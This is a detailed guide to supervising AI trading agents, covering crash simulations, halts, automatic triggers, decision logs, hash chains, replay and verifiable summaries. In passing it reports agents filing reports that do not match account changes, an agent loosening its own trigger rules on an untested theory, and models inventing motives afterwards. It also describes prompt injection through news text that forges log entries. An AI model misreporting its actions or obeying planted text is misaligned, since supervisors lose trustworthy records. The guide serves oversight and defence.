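| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source for headlines | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

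Checking the headline helps only when a headline is the cause. The fast halt works in all three cases because it responds to the price. With only the hard limits in place, 6% of the headline runs still crashed because agents sold on the news before they had lost 3%.

The researchers also tested a stop-loss that sells the position at a 3% loss instead of halting the agent. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price then fell by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their 3% thresholds, and those agents' sales triggered still more. The fast halt couldn't prevent this because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. The $97 exit in the running example is the same kind of stop-loss, selling 300 shares after a 3% loss.

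### Why one small account may still close

The simulation is good evidence that agents with identical selling rules can trigger each other's sales and that a halt breaks the cycle. It is weaker evidence that halting is better for any one investor. The simulated share is always worth $100 and other traders always buy it when it is cheap, so an agent that waits gets its money back. A real company may be worth less after bad news, so an agent that waits may not recover its losses.

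Another test, in which the researchers permanently lowered the share's true value by 8%, partly addresses this objection. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. But the value fell only once and then stayed constant, so the test provides little evidence about a company whose prospects keep getting worse for months.

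The number of agents needed for a crash also depends on the timing of their decisions and the depth of the market. When each agent had its own decision interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a headline crash in 13% of runs, down from 100%, while 600 agents caused one in 97%. In a market five times deeper, a crash took about 1,500 agents. That is 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but they would all have to trade the same company's shares on the same model's decisions.

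CrashGym offers a second comparison, in which neither kind of intervention is always better. Lu and colleagues had a language model choose between cutting borrowers' positions before an expected shock and posting a standing offer to buy. The better choice depended on whether forced selling or a shortage of buyers would do more to deepen the crash. Across 24 simulated markets, the model's average shortfall from the better choice fell by 57% when it could experiment first. However, it experimented on a close copy of the market used to score it, and no supervisor has such a copy of the real market.

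A retail customer with 300 shares of a large company can sell them without noticeably moving the price. Holding them won't prevent a crash, and the customer may be unable to afford a larger loss. The $97 exit is therefore reasonable for this account, particularly with a limit price.

A broker or software company that gives thousands of customers the same exit rule risks causing a crash when their agents all sell at once. In the simulation, spreading each agent's sale over four orders prevented headline crashes with 200 agents, but with 400 or more the market still crashed every time. A provider should make halting the default response to a shared fault and avoid having a single command that sells every customer's holdings at once.

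### Automatic triggers

A supervisor who is asleep or busy can't press either button, so code needs to respond to some conditions without waiting for a person. It can halt the agent, close its positions or go back to requiring human approval for its trades. Requiring approval suits an agent that runs correctly but is making poor decisions, because it can still propose trades while the exits run automatically. It works badly for an agent stuck in a loop, which would send the supervisor too many approval requests.

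Existing designs combine these responses in different ways. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for prediction markets that closes any position whose loss passes a set fraction of its cost. If the whole account falls too far from its peak, the agent keeps its positions but can't open new ones. AllPath's breaker restores human approval and stays tripped until a person resets it. But none of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt that bypasses the model, although the code released for seven of them can't place real orders.

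A set of triggers for the running example could look like this.

| Trigger | Setting | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Daily loss | $1,500 | Halt; leave a protective stop order at the broker |
| Drawdown | Account 5% below its peak | Require approval for every purchase; exits stay automatic |
| Order rate | Five orders in a minute or 30 in a day | Halt and cancel any order that could enlarge a position |
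| Stale data | Price more than 15 seconds old | Block new orders; halt and call the supervisor after five minutes |
| Disagreement with the broker | Records still differ after a second check | Block purchases and cap sales at the broker's figure; halt after five minutes |
| Sudden price fall | Five times the normal one-minute move | Block the model's orders for ten minutes; the $97 exit still works |

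The first two triggers catch different losses. An agent that lost $1,000 every day would never reach the daily limit, but if the losses began at the account's peak of $104,000, the drawdown breaker would trip on the sixth day, when the balance fell below $98,800. Neither trigger guarantees a maximum loss, because the price can drop overnight before any code can respond.

None of these triggers sells everything in the account. An order loop is a software fault and doesn't make the shares a bad investment. If prices are stale, the code can't estimate what a sale would fetch, and if the records don't match, it might sell shares that the account doesn't own. The only automatic sale is the $97 exit, which the supervisor has approved in advance for one position.

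#### False trips

The cost of a false trip depends on both the response and the size of the position. Suppose that closing during a real emergency avoids a further 6% fall, while a false trip means selling the position and buying it back. For the $10 million position, a false trip costs about $126,000 and a real one saves $600,000, less the $63,000 cost of selling. Automatic closing breaks even only if about one trip in five is real. For the 300 shares, a false trip costs about $6 and a real one saves about $1,800, so closing breaks even if about one trip in 300 is real. These figures leave out taxes and any price change before the account buys back, but the difference between the two positions is large enough that including them would not remove it.

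Automatic halts avoid selling costs but interrupt trading. In a calm hour of the FARSIGHT simulation, the fast halt tripped 0.6 times on average with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. Each halt lasts ten minutes, so 2.4 halts would block trading for up to 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the threshold from three times the normal one-minute variation to five times reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5. With the hard limits also on, the higher threshold kept every crash within 1.5 percentage points of its depth in runs without agents. The agents' own trades caused some of these halts, so a single small agent should trip the halt less often.

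The supervisor can estimate the false-trip rate by running the triggers for a few weeks without letting them act, and checking whether a halt would have helped after each alert. A few quiet weeks can't show how the triggers perform in a crash, so the test should also include recorded prices from a few very volatile days.

#### Who restarts the agent

A person needs to lift an automatic halt, just as with a manual one. Code can detect that prices have returned or orders have stopped, but usually not whether the original fault is gone. The ten-minute block after a sudden price fall can reasonably end by itself the first time, as it does in the simulation, but a second block on the same day should become a full halt.

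Wang and Saxena recommend that, before the restart, the supervisor save the state of the model and its memory, then replay the day with clean data to find the corrupted input. For instance, if the agent sold after a false headline, the supervisor can replay the day without that headline. If the agent then holds its shares, the headline probably caused the sale, but the supervisor needs to repeat the test a few times because a model's answers vary.

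To restart the agent after a drawdown, the supervisor has to set a new reference level, because an account that is still 5% below its peak would trip the breaker again at once. Repeated resets weaken the protection. If each one uses the current balance as the new reference, the third trip comes when the account is 14% below its original peak. A second limit, such as 10% below the highest balance ever reached, should therefore stay fixed through every reset.

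### Halt or close

The table is for a supervisor who can reach the broker and knows what the account holds. If two rows apply, the supervisor should follow the one with the larger possible loss.

| Situation | What to do with the agent | What to do with the positions |
|---|---|---|
| It sends duplicate or unexplained orders, but the holdings are acceptable | Halt | Keep them, with a stop order at the broker |
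| It has bought something the supervisor never wanted | Halt | Close, using limit prices |
| Its record differs from the broker's | Halt if the difference persists | Wait until the quantity is certain, then decide |
| It works properly but has lost 5% from the peak | Return to approval | Keep them, with exits still automatic |
| A small, heavily traded position reaches its planned exit price | Let the exit rule work | Sell in one order with a limit price |
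| A position worth 10% or more of daily volume falls sharply | Halt | Sell part of it, then the rest in stages if the reason for selling remains |
| The same fault affects thousands of customers' accounts | Halt all of them | Avoid selling together; contact customers and spread out any sales |
| The account has an uncovered short option | Halt | Buy it back promptly |
| The account has an option spread with a limited loss | Halt | Keep both legs or close them in one order; check the expiry date |
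| The market is closed | Halt | Decide before the opening whether to queue a sale |
| Nobody will be available to watch the account for several days | Halt | Close anything that could lose more than the owner can accept |

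## Recording each entry, exit and decision not to trade

After halting an agent, the supervisor has to find out what went wrong, mainly from what the software stored at the time. A decision record stores the inputs, versions, stated reason, checks, orders and fills for one decision. Brokers keep good records of orders and fills, but they don't have the headline the model received, the purchases it rejected, or the orders that the supervisor's limits blocked.

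### One entry and its exit

The table shows both records for the running example, on a day when the price falls and the $97 rule triggers the sale of the shares. Each completed order has an assumed fee of $1.

| Field | Entry: record 412 | Exit: record 431 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Buy 300 shares, limit $100 | Sell 300 shares, limit $96, reduce-only |
| Linked record | None | Closes the 300 shares from record 412 |
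| Inputs | Full headline with source and publication time; prices for the past hour; balance, position and open orders; a fingerprint of each | Price of $96.98, 1 second old; position and open orders from the broker |
| Versions | Model and its dated version; prompt 14; software 2.3; limits 6 | Exit rule 3; software 2.3; limits 6; no model |
| Settings | Sampling settings as sent to the provider; approval required from $5,000 | Sell at $97 or below |
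| Tool calls and replies | Requests for news, prices and balance, each with its full reply | Request to cancel the $103 order; broker confirmed, none filled |
| Rationale | "Headline points to higher earnings; price is up 2% in an hour" | "Price at or below $97" |
| Reasoning trace | Not returned by the provider; 1,840 tokens used | None |
| What would prove the trade wrong | Price at $97 or below, or a correction to the headline | The price condition came true |
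| Checks | Order value, position cap and price age: all passed | Quantity no larger than the broker's figure: passed |
| Human action | Supervisor approved; the card showed $100.00 | None; the supervisor had approved the rule in advance |
| Times | Decided 09:58:20; approved 10:01:05; submitted and accepted 10:01:06 | Decided 14:37:03; submitted and accepted 14:37:04 |
| Order identifiers | 412-1 for the purchase, 412-2 for the sale at $103; the broker's number for each | 431-1; the broker's number |
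| Fills | 200 at $100 at 10:01:07; 100 at $100 at 10:01:31 | 300 at $96.90 at 14:37:05 |
| Fees and result | $1; position open | $1; loss of $930, or $932 after both fees |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from data, like the digest that ties an approval to one order. It can show that a stored headline has changed, but nobody can recover the headline from it. A news site may later edit or delete the article, so the record needs the text as well as the hash.

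The record of each decision should include the exact inputs the model received. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied several hundred customer-built agents that traded cryptocurrency derivatives, mostly with simulated money. The agents saw a list of the day's three biggest gainers. They traded the third-placed instrument 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was in a similar market state but not on the list. A record that only pointed to a price database would cover both instruments but omit the list, so a reviewer would have no clue why the agent picked one over the other.

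Settings matter at least as much. In the same fleet, each step up on a five-point risk setting raised an agent's leverage, the size of its position relative to the money behind it, by 0.425. Barton and colleagues match every past decision to the settings and prompt in force at that moment. A prompt rewritten on Tuesday can't explain a trade made on Monday. The limits need version numbers too, and a sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes the version of the policy that allowed the action.

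The software should also store the settings it actually sent to the model. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, reports logs that listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models although the requests had omitted that setting. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, so anyone relying on those logs would have expected more consistent answers than the models were set up to give.

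### Why the reason must come before the order

The software should store the rationale, the exit condition and the results of the checks before it sends the order. It should then add approvals and fills as new entries with the same record number, so nothing overwrites the original.

If the agent writes its rationale at 2:40 p.m., after the sale at $96.90, the model already has the outcome. It could easily describe the purchase as a small short-term bet that reached its planned exit, even if it had forecast a large gain that morning.

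Storing the record first also makes software failures easier to sort out. If the agent crashes between storing the record and sending the order, the log contains a decision with no order, which is harmless and easy to spot. If the order were sent first, a crash could leave 300 shares in the account with no record of why the agent bought them. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer between agents and the systems they act on, enforces the safer sequence by rejecting any action that has no decision record.

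The exit condition should be compulsory. *FIDES-Live* (2026) audited 7,609 rounds of simulated trading and found that agents differed widely in how often they filled in optional commitments. Autonome, an automated trading system, has fields for a stop-loss, a time limit, a price at which the reason for the trade no longer holds, and a condition in words. Its documentation gives the example of a bitcoin purchase with a stop at $95,000 and a time limit of 24 hours. Code can reject any purchase that lacks these fields.

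A written condition is useful evidence, but it doesn't restrain the agent. Some of the prompts that Barton and colleagues tested required the model to work out how far the price could move before the exchange forcibly closed the position. Agents stated this distance in 45% of their entry decisions and chose the same position sizes anyway. The exchange closed 5.8% of those positions by force, compared with 1.2% where the agent hadn't stated the distance. Barton and colleagues explain that agents mostly did the calculation when they were already planning an aggressive trade. The $97 exit therefore has to be enforced in code as well as written in the record.

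### Decided, submitted, accepted and filled

An order is decided when the agent commits to it, submitted when the software sends it, accepted when the broker confirms that it is live, and filled when shares change hands. An approval gate adds an approval time between decision and submission. In record 412, approval took 2 minutes and 45 seconds, which was almost all the delay.

Recording a separate time for each step of a trade lets the supervisor check the agent's explanation of a delay. After the two trades in Micron missed their prices, Zhang's agent wrote itself a note attributing the misses to the wait for approval. It advised treating each trigger price as a zone extending about 1% either way, rather than concluding that the rules were faulty. The explanation may be right, but a log with only one time per trade couldn't confirm it, and the agent would be applying its rules more loosely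 on the basis of an untested theory.

The log should also record the agent's description of a trade separately from what happened in the account. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 13 models trade ten Chinese shares in a simulated market, then compared each model's report with its order request, the simulator's response and the account before and after. One model, Qwen3 235B, filed a valid report every time it traded, but 25% of those reports didn't match the change in the account. The simulator filled every valid order immediately and in full, so late or partial fills can't explain the mismatch. In *FIDES-Live*, too, account balances added up correctly while agents' reports contained errors.

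Across all the models, the audit found at least one gap at 73% of the points at which they traded. Most gaps concerned the evidence behind the trade, such as a rationale that left out a company's losses. The figure also includes cases with too little stored material to judge, so it isn't an error rate.

### Linking an exit to its entry

The record of each sale should identify the purchase it closes. Suppose the agent buys 300 shares at $100 and another 300 at $98, then sells 300 at $97. The sale lost $900 if it closed the first purchase and $300 if it closed the second. Without a link between the records, nobody can tell which purchase was closed or which purchase's exit condition applied. When one sale closes several purchases, the record should list the number of shares taken from each.

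The link also shows whether the agent kept to its plan. If it had moved the exit from $97 to $94 at noon, that change would need its own record between records 412 and 431, giving the reason and the approval. Liu and colleagues examined about 1,290 pairs of successive trades by one model in one share and checked whether anything in the record explained the later trade. They found no incoherent pairs, but 70 made only partial sense, and they couldn't judge another 27 from the archived material.

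The record of an exit made by a rule shouldn't include a rationale from the model, because the model didn't decide to exit. Autonome labels each automatic close with the trigger that caused it. Without that label, a supervisor might credit the model with good judgement for an exit it didn't choose.

### How CLQT builds its audit trail

In *CLQT*, Qu and Chen (2026) tested language models as portfolio managers and calculated every published figure from stored records. Five models traded through a year of past data, and six newer ones traded for four weeks in a broker's paper account. Each round of trading produces one record of the data gathered, the analysis, the target holdings, the orders with their costs, and the review afterwards. The record also includes the portfolio before and after, every tool call with its duration, and failed attempts.

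CLQT stores the model's proposed changes separately from those that remained after code applied the limits. In the running example, if the model proposed buying $60,000 of shares and code cut the order to $40,000, a log with only the final order would make the model look more cautious than it was.

These records mostly lack the reasoning trace. Providers generally don't return it, so CLQT keeps only a count of reasoning tokens (the words and parts of words in the trace). It also keeps the rationales, research notes and reviews that the models wrote as part of their output. Qu and Chen describe these as behaviour and self-report, not the hidden reasoning. When a provider doesn't return the trace, that field in a trading log should read "not returned". If the provider supplies a summary, the field should be labelled as a summary.

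### Decisions that led to no trade

Most decisions don't produce a trade. The fleet that Barton and colleagues studied completed 231,638 turns and 14,596 fills, or about 16 turns per fill.

A log that records only trades can mislead a supervisor about what drives the agent. Suppose the agent bought ten times last month, each time after a favourable headline and a price rise. It also decided not to trade after 90 equally favourable headlines, when the price was flat. If the log omits those 90 decisions, the supervisor could conclude that headlines drive the purchases, when the price rise appears to be the more important factor.

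A fault can also look like a cautious decision not to trade. In CLQT's paper account, when the models worked without a fixed sequence of steps, Gemini 3.5 Flash made no trades on 9 of 18 days and MiniMax M3 made none on 8. On one of those days, Gemini had built a complete argument for a portfolio of ten shares but ran out of permitted tool calls before submitting it. MiniMax had sent an empty value where the software needed a list. The software treated both failures as decisions to hold.

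Qu and Chen traced both causes from the stored records and changed how the software handled such errors. After that, neither model held on any of the six remaining days. The test was short and had no comparison group, but the original holds were clearly not a choice of strategy. Khatchadourian describes a similar flaw in an agent that sorted compliance alerts. When the software couldn't read the model's answer, it filled in "investigate", and the log didn't distinguish this default from a real decision.

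Each outcome therefore needs its own label and a few details.

| Outcome | Example | What to store besides the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The headline is favourable but the price is flat | The agent's reason |
| Refusal by the model | It declines to act on a rumour | The full reply |
| Blocked order | It tries to buy $45,000 of shares | The complete order, the limit and its value |
| Rejection by a person | The supervisor declines the purchase | Who, when, the price on the card and any reason |
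| Expired approval | Nobody answers within 10 minutes | When the card went out and when it expired |
| Rejection by the broker | The account has too little cash | The broker's error message |
| Failure | The software can't read the model's answer | The raw answer, the error and any default action |

Autonome requires the agent to end every cycle with a tool call. To hold, the agent calls the "holding" tool with a reason. A cycle with no call therefore counts as incomplete, not as a hold.

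### A hash chain with three records

A hash chain makes later changes to the log visible. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, each record has a number and a fingerprint (hash) computed from the record's contents, its number and the previous record's fingerprint. Changing a record therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one.

A toy version can be checked by hand. Each record's fingerprint comes from multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the record number and the number of shares, and keeping the last three digits. The first record uses zero as the previous fingerprint. Suppose someone later changes the first record from 300 shares to 200 and recalculates all the fingerprints.

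| Record | Original contents | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 300 | 301 | 201 |
| 2 | Hold | 109 | 409 |
| 3 | Sell 300 | 066 | 166 |

If the forger changes only the number of shares, the first record no longer matches its fingerprint of 301. If the forger also changes 301 to 201, the second record fails, because its fingerprint should now be 409. But after recalculating all three, the forger has a chain that passes every internal check. Only someone who kept a copy of the original 066 elsewhere can tell. (Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find different contents with the same fingerprint.)

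| Change to the log | Does the chain reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edits record 1 and leaves the fingerprints alone | Yes |
| Someone deletes record 2 | Yes |
| Someone deletes record 3 | Only if another party holds the last fingerprint or the record count |
| Someone rewrites record 1 and recalculates the chain | Only if another party holds the last fingerprint |
| The agent stores a false reason in record 1 from the start | No |
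| The software never stores a blocked order | No |

Deleting the last record is easy to overlook. *BioFirewall* (2026), a safety layer for genetic-design software, explains that the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like one that ended earlier. To guard against this, a retail customer could send the latest fingerprint and the record count to a relative each evening, and a firm could put them in storage that blocks changes, preferably under another company's control. CLQT's chain has no such outside copy, and Qu and Chen acknowledge that it can't expose someone who replaces and recalculates the entire store.

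### A log that is false or incomplete from the start

An outside copy doesn't help with the last two rows of the table. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that an unrecorded action changes neither the signed entries nor any copy of their fingerprints. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for such logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the reliability of coding agents' logs. They added a hash chain to one agent's software so that it could verify its own log, then made the software omit a model reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. Even without interference, SWE-agent, a widely used coding tool, failed to record some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs because it rejected the replies containing them and stored neither the replies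 nor the rejections.

Careful reading by language models didn't solve the problem either. The researchers altered one item in a copy of each of 115 records. Two of the three models flagged about half of the altered copies. The third flagged 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the untouched originals.

A second log kept outside the agent's software worked much better. It recorded the agent's actions and the traffic between the software and the model, and code checked each log against the other. On one set of runs, this check found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Nobody has run the same test on trading agents, but the design suits them well. The broker's report is already a second record of orders and fills. For holds and blocked orders, a firm can send the agent's requests to the model through a separate server that keeps its own copy.

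### Who can write to the log, and who can read it

The agent should not be able to write unrestricted text to its own log. Wang and Saxena audited the released code of seven trading designs and found that one design's decision log accepted model text that could pass for a separate entry. Text planted in a news article could therefore add a record of a decision that was never made, along with a false lesson for the agent to follow in later runs. A supervisor investigating the agent would see the same forged entry.

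Ordinary code should create every log record and fill in the times, prices, identifiers and the results of any checks. The model's text goes into the rationale field, where the software treats it as quoted text that can't start a new record. The agent's key should allow it to add records through this code but not to edit or delete them. If the agent learns from past trades, it should get the results from the broker's fills, not from its own description of them.

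In a firm, the people responsible for the agent's profits should be able to read the log but not delete entries. Other readers may need only part of it, since the full log reveals the account's size, strategy and exit prices.

Passwords and access keys also end up in logs by accident. Wang and Saxena found a data tool that gave the model an error message containing the access key after a failed download. Another program printed its key in its normal output. Code should remove keys before storing anything, and the supervisor can test this by running the agent with a dummy key and searching the log for it. If a real key reaches the log, the safest response is to revoke it, because backups may already contain copies.

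*aiAuthZ* computes each link in its hash chain from a fingerprint of the contents instead of the contents themselves. The software can therefore erase old headlines and messages once the law no longer requires them, and the chain can still be verified.

### Clocks and storage

Suppose the clock on the agent's computer runs three seconds fast. The log shows that the agent submitted a purchase order at 10:01:09, while the broker reports the first fill at 10:01:07, two seconds earlier. That error is obvious, but a smaller one could record a headline and a decision in the wrong sequence without anyone noticing. Barton and colleagues retracted an apparent trading advantage in one group of markets because it was an artifact of timestamps.

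The computer should synchronise its clock automatically and log the size of each correction. Storing times in Coordinated Universal Time avoids confusion when the clocks change. Each record should include both the broker's times and the agent's. The record numbers preserve the order of events if a clock jumps.

The log for one account needs little storage. At 40 decisions a day and 100 kilobytes each, it grows by 4 megabytes a day, or about a gigabyte a year. A large fleet can need far more. An earlier fleet in the study by Barton and colleagues used about 70 billion tokens in 21 days, or 280 gigabytes of text at roughly four characters per token. Much of that is probably the same instructions repeated, so the software can store each prompt once and refer to it by its fingerprint.

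A copy of the log should be on a different computer from the agent's. If the software can't write to the log, it should block new purchases but still let the $97 exit run, and save the record of that exit locally until the connection returns.

### Replaying a decision

A supervisor can replay record 412 by re-reading what the software stored or by running the model again. Re-reading gives the same answer every time. The order was worth $30,000 and the limit was $40,000, so code that repeats the check will pass the order again. Supervisors can also use stored outputs to answer new questions later. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), a study of a financial research agent, kept the agent's final answers so that a different model could grade them without another run.

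Running the model again may produce a different decision, even from the same headline and prices. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and fixing the temperature or random seed doesn't guarantee the same answer from a remote service. Qu and Chen traced the variation across their repeated runs to this randomness on the provider's side. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model. If the agent fetches its data again, the data may have changed, or the service that supplied it may no longer be available. The study of the research agent replaced a paid search service with the SEC's own to make its results reproducible.

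Khatchadourian measured how often agents repeat their decisions and tool calls when given the same task, using made-up compliance and data-repair tasks. On the repair task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of 50 cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. In one case, it decided in all three runs to quarantine a record with a negative trade price, but called the tool that alerts a person in only one. Comparing only the final decisions would have missed that difference. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, repeated both its decisions and its tool sequences in all 50 compliance cases, so the amount of variation depends heavily on the system.

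To test how the model responds to the original facts, the supervisor should replay the stored replies instead of fetching new data. If the agent requests something it didn't request the first time, such as a second news source, the replay should mark that request as unanswered, because returning an unrelated stored reply would make the test meaningless.

The number of runs affects how often they all agree. If an agent buys with a probability of 90% and holds otherwise, three runs all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs all agree only 43% of the time. It is therefore better to report how many runs led to each decision than whether they all agreed. If the agent buys in nine of ten replays of record 412, the purchase was typical of its response to such facts. If it buys in three, the purchase depended largely on chance, and the supervisor has good reason to keep requiring approval for trades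 of that size. Neither result shows whether the original record is accurate.

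## Turning the record into a summary a person can check

To learn why the agent bought 300 shares in the morning and sold them at a loss in the afternoon, most supervisors will read a short summary of records 412 and 431 rather than every field. Even a three-sentence summary can omit the fact that matters or describe an event that never happened. Each statement therefore needs a link to the stored data so that the supervisor can check it.

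### From the model's computation to the reader

A language model makes a decision through a huge number of arithmetic operations that nobody can read directly. Up to four texts come between those operations and the supervisor. If the supervisor could see all of them for the purchase in record 412, they might look like this.

| Text | Who writes it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The trading model, before its answer | "Up 2% in an hour, and moves like this often continue. Headline is positive but may be old news. Buy 300." |
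| Provider's summary of the trace | Often a second model | "Considered recent prices and a positive headline, then settled on a purchase." |
| Rationale | The trading model, with the order | "Headline points to higher earnings; price is up 2% in an hour" |
| Summary | A template or a model, later | "The agent bought because it expected higher earnings." |

The doubt about old news appears only in the trace, and the price rise has disappeared by the last row. The final text also adds the word "because", although the rationale listed two observations without ranking them.

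Even the trace is an unreliable basis for a summary. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes such traces as self-reported and warns that they can differ from what drove the agent's behaviour.

The largest providers never give supervisors the full reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes a summary, which newer models return only on request. Anthropic also encrypts the reasoning in saved transcripts, so supervisors can't read it there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an optional summary that may be empty. By contrast, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral returned raw reasoning to developers as of March 2026, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026).

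A provider's summary can leave out much of a model's reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that summaries of Claude models' reasoning were about a fifth as long as the original, and that the summary for one mathematics problem covered only the formatting of the answer.

A developer might try to get around this by telling the model to copy its reasoning into the rationale field. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse such requests, and a refusal during a trading cycle could make the agent miss a trade. It is safer to ask for a short reason for the order and label it as the agent's own statement.

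### Three ways to write the summary

The supervisor's own software controls only the last text in the chain, the summary. The software can produce it by filling a template from the record, giving the record to a model that had no part in the trade, or asking the trading model why it acted. For the afternoon sale, the results might look like this.

| Method | Invented output | Strength | Typical error |
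|---|---|---|---|
| Template | "Sold 300 at $96.90. Trigger: exit rule 3. Loss after fees: $932." | Same record, same text; easy to test | Repeats a wrong label every time; can't describe an unforeseen event |
| Model with the record only | "The exit rule sold the morning's 300 shares after the price fell to $96.98, for a loss of $932." | Connects several records in readable prose | Adds a cause, drops a caveat or copies the wrong number |
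| Trading model, asked afterwards | "I closed the position because momentum had faded and the earnings story no longer held." | Can answer follow-up questions | Invents a motive that fits the outcome |

If a template's labels are wrong, its summaries will be wrong too. AllPath showed an order's submission time as its fill time, and a template would have repeated that mistake in every summary. But a programmer could then correct every summary by fixing one line, whereas a model's mistakes vary from one run to the next.

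A model that writes the summary from the record needs narrow instructions. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a study of audits of agents' past actions, includes a prompt that could serve as a starting point. Under this prompt, the model must keep exact identifiers and amounts, separate established facts from missing or uncertain ones, and invent nothing. It must also treat everything in the log as data, never as instructions. This rule partly protects against prompt injection through a stored headline, but the model may not comply, so code still has to check the result.

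Asking the trading model to explain a trade afterwards is the weakest method, because the model may no longer have its earlier reasoning. In an example conversation from OpenAI, the inputs and answers carry over from one step to the next, but the reasoning does not. The model then has to construct a reason from the visible text, which by evening includes the loss. Anthropic's service can restore earlier reasoning if the software sends back the encrypted blocks, but even then the new answer is generated text. In the case of the $97 exit, a rule sold the shares, so the model had no reason of its own to report.

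The wording of the question can make an explanation less reliable. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) includes a template that gives a model a question and a predicted answer, then asks it to explain why the answer is correct. Similarly, "Explain why this was a good trade" will produce a defence of almost any trade. Another template in the paper asks why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong. That is a better question for a supervisor who wants a second opinion on a trade, but the reply is still not evidence of how the agent reached its decision.

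For most accounts, the best arrangement is to use a template for the facts and a separate model for any connecting prose. If the trading model answers questions later, its answers should carry the label "written after the trade".

### What attribution scores mean

Agents that use a trained numerical model don't write a rationale, so their summaries usually rely on feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the model's output. Two common methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME varies the inputs slightly, observes how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP starts from baseline inputs, such as their average values, replaces them with the actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs and averages the results.

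The small model from the first section computes a score of 0.2 × headline + 0.8 × price rise and buys when the score is above 0.6. If the headline averages 0.4 and the price rise 0.5, the baseline score is 0.08 + 0.40 = 0.48. On the day of the purchase, the headline was 0.5 and the price rise 0.9.

- Headline: 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.02
- Price rise: 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.32
- Total: 0.48 + 0.02 + 0.32 = 0.82

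The same inputs contribute 0.10 and 0.72 when measured against zero instead of the average. Both sets of numbers are correct, but they use different baselines, so a summary must name its baseline. A suitable sentence would be "The score was 0.82, above the threshold of 0.60; compared with an average day, the price rise added 0.32 and the headline 0.02."

SHAP values are harder to interpret when inputs interact. Suppose another model multiplies the two inputs, giving a score of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. With a baseline of zero, SHAP assigns each input half of the score, or 0.225. A supervisor might conclude that removing the headline would halve the score, but the score would fall to zero. Inputs that usually move together are also a problem because SHAP may test combinations that never occur in the market, such as excellent news with no price change.

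An attribution score describes how much an input contributed to the model's output, so a contribution of 0.32 from the price rise doesn't mean that the price has a 32% chance of rising further.

These attribution methods are less useful for an agent that takes many steps. Chaduvula and colleagues compared them with log-based diagnosis on agents that handled airline customer service and web research. Attribution could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but it couldn't reliably identify what had gone wrong in a particular run. A language model that read the logs could identify a specific fault, such as a misused tool. Based on that model's judgement, agents lost track of the current state 2.7 times as often in failed runs as in successful ones. A trading agent would make the same kind of mistake if it overlooked a partial fill.

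### Linking each claim to a stored item

The following procedure works whether a template or a model writes the summary.

1. Code copies every price, quantity, time and identifier from the record. The model never types a number.
2. Code or a model splits the text into single claims and links each one to a record and a field.
3. Code checks that the stored item exists and hasn't changed. A second check tests whether the item supports the claim.
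4. The software removes each unsupported claim or marks it as unsupported.
5. The agent's stated reasons appear in quotation marks, apart from the facts.
6. A final line lists what the record can't settle.

Suppose a model writes this account of the sale without following the procedure:

"In the afternoon the agent recognised that the earnings story was weakening and decided to cut its loss. It sold all 300 shares at $97, limiting the loss to $900. The quick exit protected the account from a further fall."

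The account reads well and describes a sensible investor. Only one of its six claims is correct.

| Claim | Stored item | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recognised that the earnings story was weakening | None; record 431 has no news among its inputs | Remove |
| The agent decided to sell | 431, versions: exit rule 3, no model | Name the rule |
| It sold all 300 shares | 431, fills: 300 | Keep |
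| It sold at $97 | 431, fills: $96.90 | Correct the price |
| The loss was $900 | 431, result: $930, or $932 after fees | Correct the amount |
| The exit prevented a larger loss | None; record 431 has no later prices | Remove |

The two wrong numbers come from the plan, in which a sale at $97 would lose $900, so a supervisor who remembered the plan might find them plausible and accept them. The corrected version can also serve as the standard layout for a single trade.

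| Part | Text | Stored item |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Sold 300 shares at $96.90 at 14:37:05 | 431, fills |
| Trigger | The price was $96.98, and exit rule 3 sells at $97 or below; no language model took part | 431, inputs and versions |
| Result | Loss of $932 after fees, on shares bought that morning at $100 | 431, result; 412, fills |
| Stated reason for buying | "Headline points to higher earnings; price is up 2% in an hour" | 412, rationale |
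| Unknown | Whether the headline or the price rise led to the purchase; why the price fell | None |

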